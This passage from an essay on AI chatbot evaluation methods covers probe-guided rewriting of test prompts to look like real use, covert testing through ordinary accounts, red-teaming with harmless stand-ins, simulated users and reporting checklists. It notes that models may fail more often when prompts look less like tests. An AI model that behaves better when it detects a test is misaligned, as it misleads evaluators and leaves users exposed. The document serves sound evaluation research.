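*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) checks whether a model's behaviour depends on how much a prompt looks like a test. The researchers scored each prompt with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 then wrote seven versions of the prompt with the same meaning and risk but fewer signs of a test, such as heavy formatting. The researchers kept the version that looked most like real use and compared the model's answers to that version and the original.

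If rewriting the test prompts to sound more natural raises the failure rate from 5% to 8%, the original test probably made the model look safer than it is. But the rewrite may also have made the prompts clearer or more tempting, which could explain the increase. An evaluator should therefore have people check that both versions of each prompt contain the same request, and report both rates.

Evaluators can also run tests through the ordinary product. Before sending covert actors to clinics, medical researchers often seek what Aujla and colleagues call "in-principle consent", where health workers agree to a visit without knowing when it will happen. An AI company could likewise agree to let outside evaluators open ordinary accounts without telling it when. That would remove the separate test interface, although a simulated user could still be recognizable as simulated.

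**Raters who know the user's context.** A rater needs the facts about the user that determine how dangerous a reply is. In NIST's pilot, ordinary users rated the conversations they had taken part in, and trained annotators rated them from the transcript. Users' ratings indicated more risk than annotators' did on the TV task (5.00 against 3.58), but less on the other two tasks. A viewer knows which episode they have reached, which may explain why users noticed spoilers that annotators missed. Users may be worse than annotators at noticing a wrong train time. It makes sense to collect both kinds of rating and to give annotators the user's circumstances along with the transcript.

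### Which harms researchers can check with people

A validation sample needs real people, and whether it is acceptable to use them depends on how much a failure could harm them. The risk is small in everyday tasks such as shopping, where the deliberately bad chatbot in the ConvApparel study could do little worse than annoy people. Secretly assigning such a chatbot to severely depressed people would be indefensible. For studies of medical advice, having participants act out an illness is a reasonable compromise, because nobody's treatment depends on the answer.

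Researchers can use a harmless substitute for dangerous information. NIST asked its red-teamers to make a chatbot reveal the endings of TV series, as a stand-in for private or dangerous information, so they could attack the system as hard as they liked. The failure rate probably won't carry over, because developers put far more effort into protecting instructions for weapons than TV plots. People's reactions to refusals, such as how often they rephrase and when they give up, may carry over better.

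For *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two ethics committees waived the requirement for clinicians to consent to visits from actors posing as patients. They accepted that asking for consent would threaten the study's validity and make the actors easier to detect, and that taking part involved no more than minimal risk to clinicians or actors. The researchers also trained the actors to avoid harm such as unnecessary injections.

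The argument about validity is weaker in a chatbot test, because researchers can ask the user, who is the person at risk, for consent without revealing the test to the chatbot. The standard of minimal risk applies directly. It could allow researchers to study adults who already talk to a released chatbot about their distress, with a clinician ready to step in, since the study would add little to the risk they already face. It would rule out assigning a suicidal teenager to an untested chatbot, even if the teenager and a parent agreed.

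Donated records can supply much of what such an experiment would have measured. They show how people in distress open a conversation, what they leave out and how often they reject help. Evaluators can use the real frequencies of these behaviors to reweight results obtained with stand-ins. The records also contain real users' reactions to an older chatbot.

If the older chatbot is still available, evaluators can run the simulator with it and compare the results with the donated conversations. Suppose the older chatbot failed in 9% of the donated conversations and fails in 6% of simulated ones on the same problems, while a new chatbot fails in 2% of simulated conversations. If the simulator always understates the rate by three percentage points, the new chatbot's real rate is 5%, but if it always finds two thirds of the failures, the real rate is 3%. Records from one old chatbot aren't enough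 to show which assumption is right, so evaluators should report both rates.

Like replay, donated records leave out how the person would have reacted to the new chatbot, and they rarely show what the person did next. People who donate also differ from those who don't. Someone who was seriously harmed may be unable to donate, and someone ashamed of a conversation may have deleted it. A company can avoid some of these problems by comparing its forecasts with real use after a release, as Williams and colleagues did, but by then users have already encountered the failures.

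### What to disclose

Several guides published since 2025 cover parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how AI companies report tests for chemical and biological risks. Readers grade a report on each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring and make test conditions resemble those of use as far as practical. The guidance also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evidence of external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test. But the NAAIMES guidance doesn't cover red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of whether AI makes people more capable, and most tests with stand-ins fall into those categories.

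Medicine has a more closely matching guide. Kunow and Langer (2025), in *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, describe CRiSPHe, a reporting checklist for simulated-patient studies that grew out of a survey of experts on pharmacy research. *Using the Simulated Patient Method to Evaluate the Community Pharmacy Management* applied a checklist of this kind to eight studies of childhood diarrhoea. Six gave the number of simulated patients, but none clearly described how it had kept differences between them small. Pachanov and colleagues reviewed 163 reports and found that 20 gave no information on ethical approval.

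Combining these guides with the corrections above gives a short list for each of the four claims that a test can support:

- **A failure can happen.** The full conversation, the version and settings of the system, the number of attempts, and any access that ordinary users lack. If there were no failures, the number of independent cases, the bound from the rule of three, and the testers' time and skills.
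- **One system is worse than another.** Whether both systems faced the same cases, attempts and scoring, which models played the users and judged the replies, who made those models, and whether the order changes with a different simulator. The results for each type of user as well as the average.
- **How often the failure happens in use.** The source of the assumed mix of users and the groups that are missing from it. The size of the validation sample and how the evaluator recruited it, the human and simulated rates before correction, the corrected rate with its confidence interval, and the result of the detection check.
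- **How much harm follows.** Any evidence of what people did after the conversation, how long the researchers followed them, and how severe the outcomes were. Without such evidence, a plain statement that the test did not measure harm.
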